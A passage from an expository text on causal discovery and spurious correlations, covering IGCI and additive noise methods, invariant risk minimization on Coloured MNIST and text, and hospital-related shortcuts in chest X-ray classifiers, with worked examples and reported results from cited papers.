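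Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, explain the general point using d-separation, the usual rule for reading independences from a causal graph. When some variables determine others, every independence the rule finds still holds, but the rule can miss some. They worked out when a linear system with such variables is identifiable. Their model requires each effect to have at least one source of variation that its direct cause lacks. Two variables together may determine a third, but one variable may not determine another by itself. They exclude that case because observations of such a pair cannot show which variable is the cause.

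The problem arises in practice when researchers pool data from several places. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, consider river flow in different catchments. Adding a label for each catchment lets an algorithm account for unrecorded local conditions, such as vegetation. But each catchment has a single altitude, so when the algorithm holds the label constant, altitude can't vary and appears to have no effect. Günther and colleagues avoid this by testing the recorded conditions before adding the labels, which then account only for what the recorded conditions don't explain.

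### Direction without noise

If Y = f(X) with no noise, and f is invertible, each variable determines the other, so the residuals don't reveal the causal direction. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) claims that a method called information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) can still identify it. IGCI relies on a specific form of independence between mechanism and input, in which the values of the cause do not cluster where f is especially steep or flat.

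Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Y = X². Half the values of X are below 0.5, so half the values of Y are below 0.25. The values of Y crowd together near zero because the square function is flat there. In the other direction, X is the square root of Y, and the square root function is steepest near zero, where values of Y are most common. This match between the distribution of Y and the slope of the square root function would be a coincidence if Y were the cause, but if X is the cause, squaring X produces it.

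With both variables scaled to run from 0 to 1, IGCI measures this by averaging the logarithm of the slope of f over the data:

C = ∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx

where p(x) is the density of X. A negative C means that X is the cause. Here C = log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, so the method gets the direction right. For a straight line the slope is 1 everywhere and C is zero, so the method has nothing to say. This fits the conclusion of Yang and colleagues, whose models are linear.

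The data cannot confirm IGCI's assumption. Suppose X still causes Y through Y = X², but large values of X are more common, with density p(x) = 2x. Then Y is uniformly distributed and C = log 2 − 1/2 ≈ +0.19, which would wrongly indicate that Y causes X. This error is unavoidable because a uniformly distributed Y that caused X through X = √Y would produce identical data.

In simulations, Daniušis and colleagues combined five distributions of the cause with four simple power functions, such as the square and the cube root, and ran each combination 100 times without noise. The method was right every time in 16 of the 20 combinations and wrong every time in the other four, where the cause clustered around the steepest part of the function. With more irregular functions, whose steep parts were unlikely to line up with every cluster, it was right in 85% to 100% of runs.

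Another test of IGCI used water levels at 22 cities along the Rhine, where upstream levels influence downstream ones. The method identified the upstream city in 189 of 231 pairs, or 82%. These pairs are far from independent, since each city appears in 21 of them.

### Accuracy on real pairs

Daniušis and colleagues reported 78% accuracy for IGCI on 51 pairs from an early version of the benchmark. Mooij and colleagues then tested 37 variants of both approaches on the larger version, leaving out five pairs in which a variable had more than one dimension. They gave each dataset the same total weight because some datasets contribute several similar pairs. One dataset on abalone, for example, contributes several that all relate the shellfish's age to some measure of its weight. With this weighting, the pairs tested count as 37 independent pairs.

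The original additive noise method chose the right direction 63% of the time and another variant 69%, each with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points either way. Guessing would average 50%, but on 37 pairs it would reach 63% roughly once in ten to twenty tries. With so many variants in the comparison, one of them could easily do that well by luck. Mooij and colleagues estimate that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to count as significant. The real pairs alone do not establish that the additive noise method works, but it also did well on simulated data, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

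The results for IGCI were more troubling. Its original versions did better than chance on the benchmark, though by less than before. When Mooij and colleagues added random noise a billionth the size of each variable's standard deviation, accuracy fell to chance under one common way of scaling the data. Rounding probably contributes to this, because the method relies on gaps between neighbouring values, and rounded values often coincide. One of the best IGCI variants did little more than compare each variable's standard deviation with its range. It performed well on the real pairs but no better than chance on most of the simulated ones, so it may itself be a kind of shortcut that relies on a regularity in how this benchmark's variables happen to be distributed.

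### Hidden common causes

Everything so far assumes that one of the two variables causes the other. Mooij and colleagues also ran simulations in which a hidden confounder affected both variables about as strongly as X affected Y. The additive noise methods that used their preferred independence test still did reasonably well, with accuracies between 63% and 85% across all the real and simulated data. But X did cause Y in those simulations, so one of the two permitted answers was correct. Land area may explain the whole correlation between storks and births, in which case both answers would be wrong. Mooij and colleagues do not claim their methods could detect this.

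Selection can have a similar effect. In one example, a mechanic sees only cars that won't start. Among those cars, the ones with good batteries are more likely to have broken starters, although neither part affects the other.

Sometimes the residuals give a warning. If they depend on the supposed cause in both directions, the additive noise model is wrong, and a confounder is one possible reason. Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, tried to go further and identify the confounder. They assume that a hidden variable T causes both X and Y, each with its own noise:

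X = u(T) + N_X

Y = v(T) + N_Y

If the noise term N_X is tiny, X is almost a copy of T, so it is reasonable to say X causes Y. If both noise terms are large, T is a separate common cause. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that no natural threshold separates the two cases. Their proof covers only a limiting case in which the noise is small compared with the curvature of the relationship. They exclude deterministic pairs, and linear relationships with Gaussian noise are again unidentifiable. If X causes Y and a confounder also affects both, the model usually doesn't fit at all.

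Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, dropped the assumption of additive noise and compared only how probable each explanation is. They assume that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism are drawn independently, with all possibilities equally likely. For two yes-or-no variables without confounding, the variable with the larger variance, meaning the more evenly split one, is then more probably the effect. The rule can't pick a direction in the table of storks and births, because both variables split the countries in half. Even under ideal conditions, the rule is wrong about 40% of the time for yes-or-no variables. With ten possible values for each variable, the error falls below 0.1%.

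That low error rate depends on the assumption about which distributions are likely in nature. Chalupka and colleagues point out that a different assumption can reverse every answer and raise the error to 100%. When they tested a wide range of alternatives, the average error rose only slightly. But the rule for yes-or-no variables is roughly the opposite of IGCI's, which treats the more evenly spread variable as the cause. The two rules apply to different kinds of data, and neither can be justified by the data alone.

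### Neural networks that predict causal graphs

In supervised causal discovery, researchers generate many artificial datasets from known causal graphs and train a neural network to predict the graph from the data. *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-based Supervised Causal Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained this way on pairs have outperformed both additive noise methods and IGCI. The approach still relies on assumptions, which are now in the simulator, because a network can learn the signs of direction only from the mechanisms its designers chose to simulate.

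Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the simulator includes causal structures that can't be told apart using the data. Half of the datasets come from the chain X → T → Y and half from the reverse chain, X ← T ← Y. All the relationships are linear and Gaussian, with variances that make the two chains produce exactly the same distribution. Even with a larger network or more data, the best possible prediction gives each arrow a 50% chance of pointing either way.

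Many of these networks also choose each arrow separately, so a quarter of the time they produce X → T ← Y. This graph matches neither chain and is inconsistent with the data, because it implies that X and Y are independent when they are correlated. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of similar graphs with more variables, the rate of impossible results can approach 1 − 2/e, or about 26%, even for a perfectly trained network.

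This second error comes from the architecture and is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues built a network, SiCL, that predicts only what observational data can identify in general, which is which variables have a direct link and where two arrows from unlinked variables meet at a third. On the real Sachs dataset, it made fewer than half as many errors as other networks of this kind. For the two chains, SiCL can establish that T lies between X and Y, but it does not predict the direction. CSIvA, an earlier network that tries to recover every arrow, also requires interventional data.

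## Coloured digits: when a noisy label makes the shortcut informative

In the cause-and-effect pairs, noise helped because it sometimes revealed which variable was the cause. But noise in a label can also do harm by making a shortcut worth using. The standard demonstration is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made from MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

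They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label, which we can call "low", and the digits 5 to 9 another, "high". They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each image according to the resulting noisy label rather than the digit itself, normally green for "low" and red for "high". The colour was wrong in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The shape of the digit is the core feature C, the colour is the shortcut S, and the noisy label is Y.

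### Why the best predictor follows colour

Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of images from both training environments, so the colour is wrong 15% of the time on average. The label flips and the colour errors are independent, which gives four kinds of image.

| The label matches | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% |
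| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

Shape and colour agree in the first and last rows, which make up 67.5% of the images. In those images, the label matches both 63.75/67.5 = 94% of the time. Shape and colour disagree in the other 32.5%, where the label matches the colour 21.25/32.5 = 65% of the time. So the best guess is the colour, whatever the shape. Shape affects only how confident the model should be, 94% or 65%. A rule that follows colour is right for 85% of the images, compared with 75% for a rule that follows shape.

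Because colour is assigned after the label flip, it carries information about whether a flip occurred, which the digit's shape can't provide. A red 3, for example, either had its label flipped to "high" and then got the correct colour, or still has the label "low" and got the wrong colour. The first is nearly twice as likely.

In the stars and moons example, shape and position had no overlap, so the data didn't favour either. In the coloured digits, every combination of shape and colour is common, and the data determine the optimal predictor exactly, but that predictor doesn't follow the digit.

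### Removing the noise, or moving it

Let η be the share of flipped labels and p the share of wrong colours. When shape and colour disagree, the odds that the label matches the shape are

(1 − η)p / [η(1 − p)]

With η = 0.25 and p = 0.15, the odds are about 0.53 to 1. They are 1 to 1 when η equals p, and they grow without limit as η shrinks. With no label flips, the label always matches the shape, so colour adds nothing once we know the shape. Even a little label noise makes colour informative. With 5% of labels flipped and p still 0.15, the best guess follows the shape, but the probability that it is correct is 99% when the colour agrees and 77% when it doesn't.

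Arjovsky and colleagues have a version with continuous quantities, in which a cause X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂:

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = Y + M

If M has variance 1 and N has variance τ², the best linear predictor of Y gives X₁ a weight of 1/(τ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of τ²/(τ² + 1). All of the weight is on the cause, X₁, when τ² = 0, but about 91% is on the effect, X₂, when τ² = 10.

Label noise does no harm, though, if the colour is neither an effect of the label nor linked to it by a hidden cause. This is the case if someone first colours the digits according to their shape, with 15% errors, and then flips a quarter of the labels, even though the amount of noise is the same as before.

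| Design | Accuracy of the colour rule | Accuracy of the shape rule | Label matches shape, when colour agrees | Label matches shape, when colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels, then colour by label | 85% | 75% | 94% | 35% |
| No flips | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour by shape, then flip labels | 67.5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the bottom row, the label matches the shape 75% of the time regardless of colour, so the optimal predictor ignores colour. A hidden cause of both the colours and the label flips would make colour informative again, just as the two photo agencies made the background informative.

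### What a second environment reveals

In the pooled training data, nothing marks colour as the less trustworthy feature. The difference appears when we keep the environments apart.

| Environment | Label matches shape | Label matches colour | Label matches colour, when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% | 57% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% | 75% |
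| Test environment | 75% | 10% | 4% |

Only the relationship between shape and label is the same everywhere. Even without the test environment, the change from 80% to 90% is a sign that colour may not be reliable elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers routinely destroy this kind of evidence. The people who compiled MNIST, for instance, mixed digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

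Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method that uses the differences. It looks for a representation Φ, meaning a function that extracts features from the input, such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every training environment:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. Without the constraint, this is ordinary training on the pooled data, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization. The constrained problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. In this practical version, IRMv1, the model Φ outputs a prediction directly, and w is just a multiplier fixed at 1:

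minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ]

The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the error in an environment would change if someone scaled all the model's outputs slightly up or down. It is zero if the scale is already right for that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A model that uses only colour would learn from the pooled images to be 85% confident. That is too confident for the first environment, where the colour is right 80% of the time, and not confident enough for the second, where it is right 90% of the time. A model that uses only shape would be 75% confident, which is correct in both, so its penalty is zero. But the colour model makes smaller prediction errors. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, the shape model has a lower total loss than this colour model only when λ is above about 19.

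Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the coloured digits, ten times with each method.

| Method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape rule | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network mostly followed colour. Its training accuracy was slightly above 85%, the most that any rule could achieve on new images from these environments, so it had probably memorized some of the flipped labels. Without being told that colour was misleading, IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a network that couldn't see colour, using only the division of the training data into two groups.

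The division has to be informative. Two random halves of one dataset don't help because they follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relationship.

### When the shape contains everything

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, separate two situations that look alike. Invariant features are those whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, like the shape of the digits. They are fully informative if nothing else in the input X helps to predict the label once we know them:

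Y ⊥ X | Φ*(X) in every environment

where Φ*(X) stands for the invariant features and ⊥ for independence. Otherwise they are partially informative. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape is only partially informative. It is fully informative if nobody flips the labels, and also if the flips come after the colouring.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets are of the fully informative kind, because the annotator looks at the object and ignores the rest. If a photograph is blurred, though, the annotator may use the background to guess what the object is.

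Ahuja and colleagues report that on a variant of Coloured MNIST where shape is fully informative about the label, IRM did no better than ordinary training, and both failed. They explain this with an example in which shape and colour are each 0 or 1 and the label equals the shape. Suppose a classifier adds the shape to half the colour and answers 1 if the total is above 0.75. It is right for all four combinations, in any number of environments, so if we count only wrong answers, neither ordinary training nor IRM rules it out. But the classifier gives some weight to colour, so if a new environment contains a colour value of 2, it answers 1 even when the shape is 0.

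This is a failure of overlap, since no training image had a colour value of 2. It doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, which concerned only combinations that occur in training. If a model fails on the same two colours it trained on, the explanation must be something else, such as a training procedure that favours easy features. For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results if the invariant features take values at test time that never occurred in training. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because a straight line fitted in one range extends to the next. Ahuja and colleagues also propose adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation retains and, in the example, favours dropping colour altogether.

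Arjovsky and colleagues had reached a similar view of noise-free labels. Their paper ends with an imagined conversation between two students, one of whom argues that when some rule makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training is a sensible way to look for it, though it would need data from many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expect such a rule to exist in most image classification tasks, because several annotators often check each label and so remove most of the noise. One of their exceptions is an X-ray labelled from a biopsy, because nobody produced that label by looking at the image.

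### How many environments, and how different

Two environments were enough to expose colour as a shortcut, but the background of a photograph can vary in far more ways. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label is generated first, and the invariant and environmental features then vary around averages that depend on it. The invariant features have the same averages in every environment, while the environmental features' averages differ between environments.

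If the input is a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features and the data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. With fewer environments, its solution relies partly on the environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one. Colour has one dimension, so two environments are enough by this count. For complex data, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental dimensions than environments.

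Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works in a linear setting with enough environments, but acknowledged that they couldn't extend the proof to non-linear models. For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM objective and is almost identical to the best invariant predictor on the training distribution. In an environment different enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinary model on almost every input. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The IRM objective therefore doesn't exclude such a predictor, but this doesn't show that training would find it. In the published experiment, training evidently found a better one.

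Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can miss an invariance that the full method would capture, even on very simple problems closely modelled on the ones that motivated IRM. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and small samples make them worse.

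How different the environments are matters as well as how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference with a number γ. When the shifts originate in the label, as with the coloured digits, they find a threshold for the amount of data needed, proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions of the input, k the number that are invariant, and |E| the number of environments. Environments that differ a tenth as much therefore require a hundred times as much data. The lender who added noise to its forecasts faced the same exchange rate.

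Zhou and colleagues also describe problems in which a moderate amount of data identifies the invariant structure, but only an exhaustive search could find it. Any fast algorithm for these problems would contradict an assumption they make about computational difficulty. If the assumption is right, even data that identify the structure in principle may be of no practical use.

### Tests on text

In earlier tests on text, IRM helped when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias, but did little when they used natural divisions such as genre. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on news articles, book reviews and film plots. They created shortcuts in three ways: by inserting words that depended on the label, as with the coloured digits; by inserting words that depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the label;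 and by selecting texts so that some feature correlated with the label. Each shortcut differed in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the test.

Their results for the first kind of shortcut show the effect of label noise. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, with λ = 100 for IRM.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% of labels wrong | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
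| News topics | Ordinary training | 80.7% | 64.5% | 41.0% | 30.9% |
| News topics | IRM | 73.3% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness of book reviews | Ordinary training | 41.2% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Helpfulness of book reviews | IRM | 67.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Film genre | Ordinary training | 51.6% | 35.0% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Film genre | IRM | 68.5% | 71.6% | 73.3% | 73.8% |

As expected from the arithmetic, ordinary training relied more on the shortcut as the labels got noisier, while IRM's performance stayed about the same or improved. Without added noise, ordinary training beat IRM on news topics. It did badly on the other two datasets even then, probably because their labels are already uncertain. The text of a review doesn't determine how many readers will vote it helpful, and this uncertainty acts as label noise.

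In their main comparison, Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM did better than ordinary training in the test environment for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 7 to 58 percentage points. It scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. The evidence is weaker for shortcuts that come from hidden common causes, because in the paper's separate table of settings for λ, ordinary training beats every version of IRM on those shortcuts, on all three datasets and at every noise level. The two sets of runs may have used shortcuts of different strength, but the paper describes IRM as consistently better in both.

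Grunenwald and colleagues also used real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. They resampled the biographies so that the correlation was 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other and reversed in the test data, and they mislabelled a quarter of the examples. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised the average test accuracy from 43% to 79%. As with the coloured digits, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance and arranged environments that exposed it. They also trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the results may not carry over to models trained in full.

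When the label causes the input, as a film's genre shapes its plot summary, the proportion of each label must also stay the same across environments. Otherwise the best prediction changes between environments, as it did for warm weather stations in two countries, and forcing a single classifier on all of them does harm. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportions the same.

### Finding the causal direction from changes

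Differences between environments can also show which of two variables is the cause, without any assumption about the form of the equations. The first two countries in the following table are from the weather-station example, and the third has a warmer climate.

| Country | Stations in valleys | Valley stations that are warm | Mountain stations that are warm | All stations that are warm | Warm stations that are in valleys |
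|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Third | 50% | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 76% |

Only the distribution of altitude changes between the first and second countries, and only the mechanism, the chance of warmth at each altitude, changes between the first and third. But if we describe the same data as temperature causing altitude, the distribution of temperature and the supposed mechanism both change in both comparisons. They would have to change together in just the right way, which is implausible if causes and mechanisms vary independently.

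In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of change cause variability and the second mechanism variability. They prove that either one is enough to identify the causal direction between two variables. An earlier theorem covered the case where both the cause and the mechanism vary. If neither varies, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the direction can't be identified without other assumptions.

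The theorem concerns exchangeable data, for which the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. Stations from a randomly chosen country are exchangeable, but they are not independent draws from one known distribution, because we learn something from the first few about the country, and so about the next station. Pooling and shuffling the countries would remove that information. Arjovsky and colleagues objected to shuffling digits for the same reason.

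Like the PC algorithm, the proof relies on faithfulness. It also assumes no hidden common cause, so it doesn't cover storks and births if development causes both. It doesn't cover Coloured MNIST either. The two colours are about equally common in every environment, and so are the two labels, so "label causes colour" and "colour causes label" fit the changes equally well. IRM can still reject colour there, because it only has to detect that the relationship between colour and label is unstable.

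### Do causal predictors do better in new places?

All of this suggests that a model should do better in new environments if it uses only the causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks using real tabular data on subjects such as income, voting and hospital stays. The data for each task divided naturally into groups of people, so they could train a model on some groups and test it on another.

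For each task, they sorted the features using published research. For diabetes, they counted four of the 25 features as clearly causal, including education and former smoking. They classed features like obesity and exercise as "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them, and listed high blood pressure among the effects of the disease. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features.

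In all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, the models that used every feature were the most accurate on both familiar and new groups. Models that used only the clearly causal features did worst, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the most common answer. Accuracy also fell at least as much for causal models as for the others when they moved to a new group. In the five tasks with known effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new groups. IRM and four related methods, which Nastl and Hardt could test on eight tasks, never beat standard models that used the arguably causal features.

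The result fits an earlier finding by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, that on images no method designed for new environments consistently beat ordinary training.

One reply is that the causal models had too few features. The theory guarantees stability only for a model that includes all the direct causes of the label, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict selection may leave some out. For predicting length of stay in intensive care, they kept only five of 7,491 features. This reply is less convincing for the arguably causal sets, which were much larger and still gave no advantage.

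A better reply is that the theoretical guarantee covers the worst case, in which the features may change without limit. In Coloured MNIST, the shape rule is right 75% of the time in every environment, and the colour rule does better wherever fewer than 25% of the colours are wrong. If every new environment resembled the two in training, colour would be the better choice. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features do better only after a strong shift.

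How much weight to give rare environments where a model does badly depends on what the model is for. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) propose choosing the predictor with the lowest error bound that holds in a share α of environments. Suppose the colour is wrong 10% to 20% of the time in 95% of new environments, and 90% of the time in the rest. The method then chooses the colour rule for any α up to 0.95 and the shape rule for any higher α. The colour rule also has the lower average error, about 19% against 25%. A shop sorting its mail might reasonably accept the risk of using colour, but a hospital might not. Under certain conditions, the method recovers the causal predictor as α approaches 1.

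Nastl and Hardt suggest their own explanation, which is that the best predictor for one group is the best for all of them if the groups differ only in how common each kind of case is. This is true when the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same chance of each label. It isn't true of Coloured MNIST, where a red 3 is probably "high" in training and almost certainly "low" in the test.

Their result also doesn't show that shortcuts are harmless. They sorted features by whether those features cause the label, so some of the effects that improved their models may have been core features, like the shadow on an X-ray.

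Still, these 16 datasets were easy to find, and none of them favoured the causal features. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the burden of proof is now on supporters of causal methods to find real data where those methods help. They mention two medical candidates from other research: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system.

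## Chest X-rays: the hospital as an unrecorded common cause

Researchers chose how often colour and label would match in the coloured digits, but hospitals create such correlations in medical scans unintentionally. A hospital's scanners and procedures leave traces in its images. The hospital also determines which patients it scans, and therefore how common a disease is among them. A network that detects the traces can use them to predict the disease.

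### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
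| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted a patient as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

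They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. All the results below are for X-rays the networks had not trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
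| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on their combined test set, but within each system it did about as well as a network trained on that system alone. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from comparing patients at different hospitals. If we pair a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it from the combined set, in about three-quarters of pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone scores 0.861.

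A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 96% of Indiana's. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

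To isolate the effect of disease rates, they also drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two larger hospital systems. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each system varied between sets.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
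| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more informative about the disease, the network did better at familiar hospitals and worse at Indiana. The gap between the two columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one. The decline within the Indiana column is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and each figure could be off by about 0.09 either way. In the first experiment, the network trained on both systems had the highest score at Indiana, so pooling did no visible harm there, but its internal score of 0.931 was too high an estimate of its performance at Indiana.

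### The same sign at two hospitals

The causal graph has the hospital at its centre:

scan markings ← hospital → pneumonia → sign on the lung

The arrow from hospital to pneumonia reflects which patients the hospital scans. The lung sign is the core feature C, the markings are the shortcut S, and pneumonia is the label Y. If the dataset doesn't record the hospital, the hospital is an unobserved confounder of S and Y.

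Suppose the sign appears in 50% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. Finding the sign then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 5, its likelihood ratio. At a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, the odds rise from 3/7 to 15/7, which is a probability of 68%. At a hospital where 2% have it, the odds rise from 2/98 to 10/98, a probability of 9%. The table adds a new hospital with a rate of 10%.

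| Hospital | Pneumonia rate | Chance of pneumonia with the sign | Chance without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 68% | 19% |
| Second | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| New | 10% | 36% | 6% |

A patient without the sign at the first hospital is more likely to have pneumonia than a patient with the sign at the second. The optimal predictor for these two hospitals therefore has to use the markings. The problem arises because the hospital is a common cause and the sign is an imperfect effect of the disease. It does not come from a lack of overlap, since both hospitals have patients of every kind. If the sign were perfect, the markings would add nothing, just as the colour of the digits adds nothing when nobody flips the labels.

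Suppose the new hospital has the same scanners as the first, so its images have the same markings. A model trained on the first two hospitals predicts a 68% chance of pneumonia for a patient with the sign, when the correct figure is 36%. Across all patients at the new hospital, it predicts 26 cases per hundred when there are 10.

The AUC would not reveal this error. Every scan at the new hospital has the same markings, so the model still ranks patients with the sign above patients without it. The lower AUCs at Indiana, if they are real, need another explanation. Some Indiana scans may have looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did, or the networks may have learned less about the lungs because the hospital was an easy clue.

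### Why more scans do not help

The 68% and 9% are the correct probabilities at the first two hospitals. As with the two photo agencies, more data from the same sources would only make a model's estimates of them more precise. *When More is Less* (2023) describes how adding a second hospital's data can even create the problem, by introducing a correlation between hospital and disease that makes a model do worse on patients for whom the hospital is a misleading clue. Pooling can still help overall, for example if the original hospital had too few sick patients for a model to learn what the disease looks like.

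The hospital is unrecorded even though a network can recognize it from most parts of an image, because the pixels contain only the markings, which are an effect of the hospital. A model can learn from these markings that one kind of image goes with a 30% disease rate, but not that the rate belongs to the hospital's patients and won't carry over if the scanner is used elsewhere. Without a column that names the hospital, an analyst can't compare patients within a hospital, balance the disease rates or hold one hospital back for testing.

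The same thing can happen inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking at the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

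### Later evidence on medical shortcuts

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network identified which of four public collections an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove a diagnostic model uses an image's source. That review describes an experiment on tissue slides in which a researcher removed most of the hospital information from a model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

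Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, propose a more direct test. They train a cancer classifier without any slides from one medical centre, then retrain it after adding that centre's slides of every cancer type except one. If the classifier relies on the tissue, the extra slides shouldn't make it worse at recognizing the missing type. If it relies on the centre's artefacts, it will mistake slides of the missing type for a type it has already seen from that centre.

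Their measure is the rise in the error rate for the missing type minus the average rise for the other types. For example, if the error rate rose from 20% to 60% for the missing type and fell from 20% to 10% for the others, the measure would be 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. Kheiri and colleagues report that models trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a widely used collection of slides from many centres, depend substantially on such artefacts. The test requires knowing which centre each slide came from.

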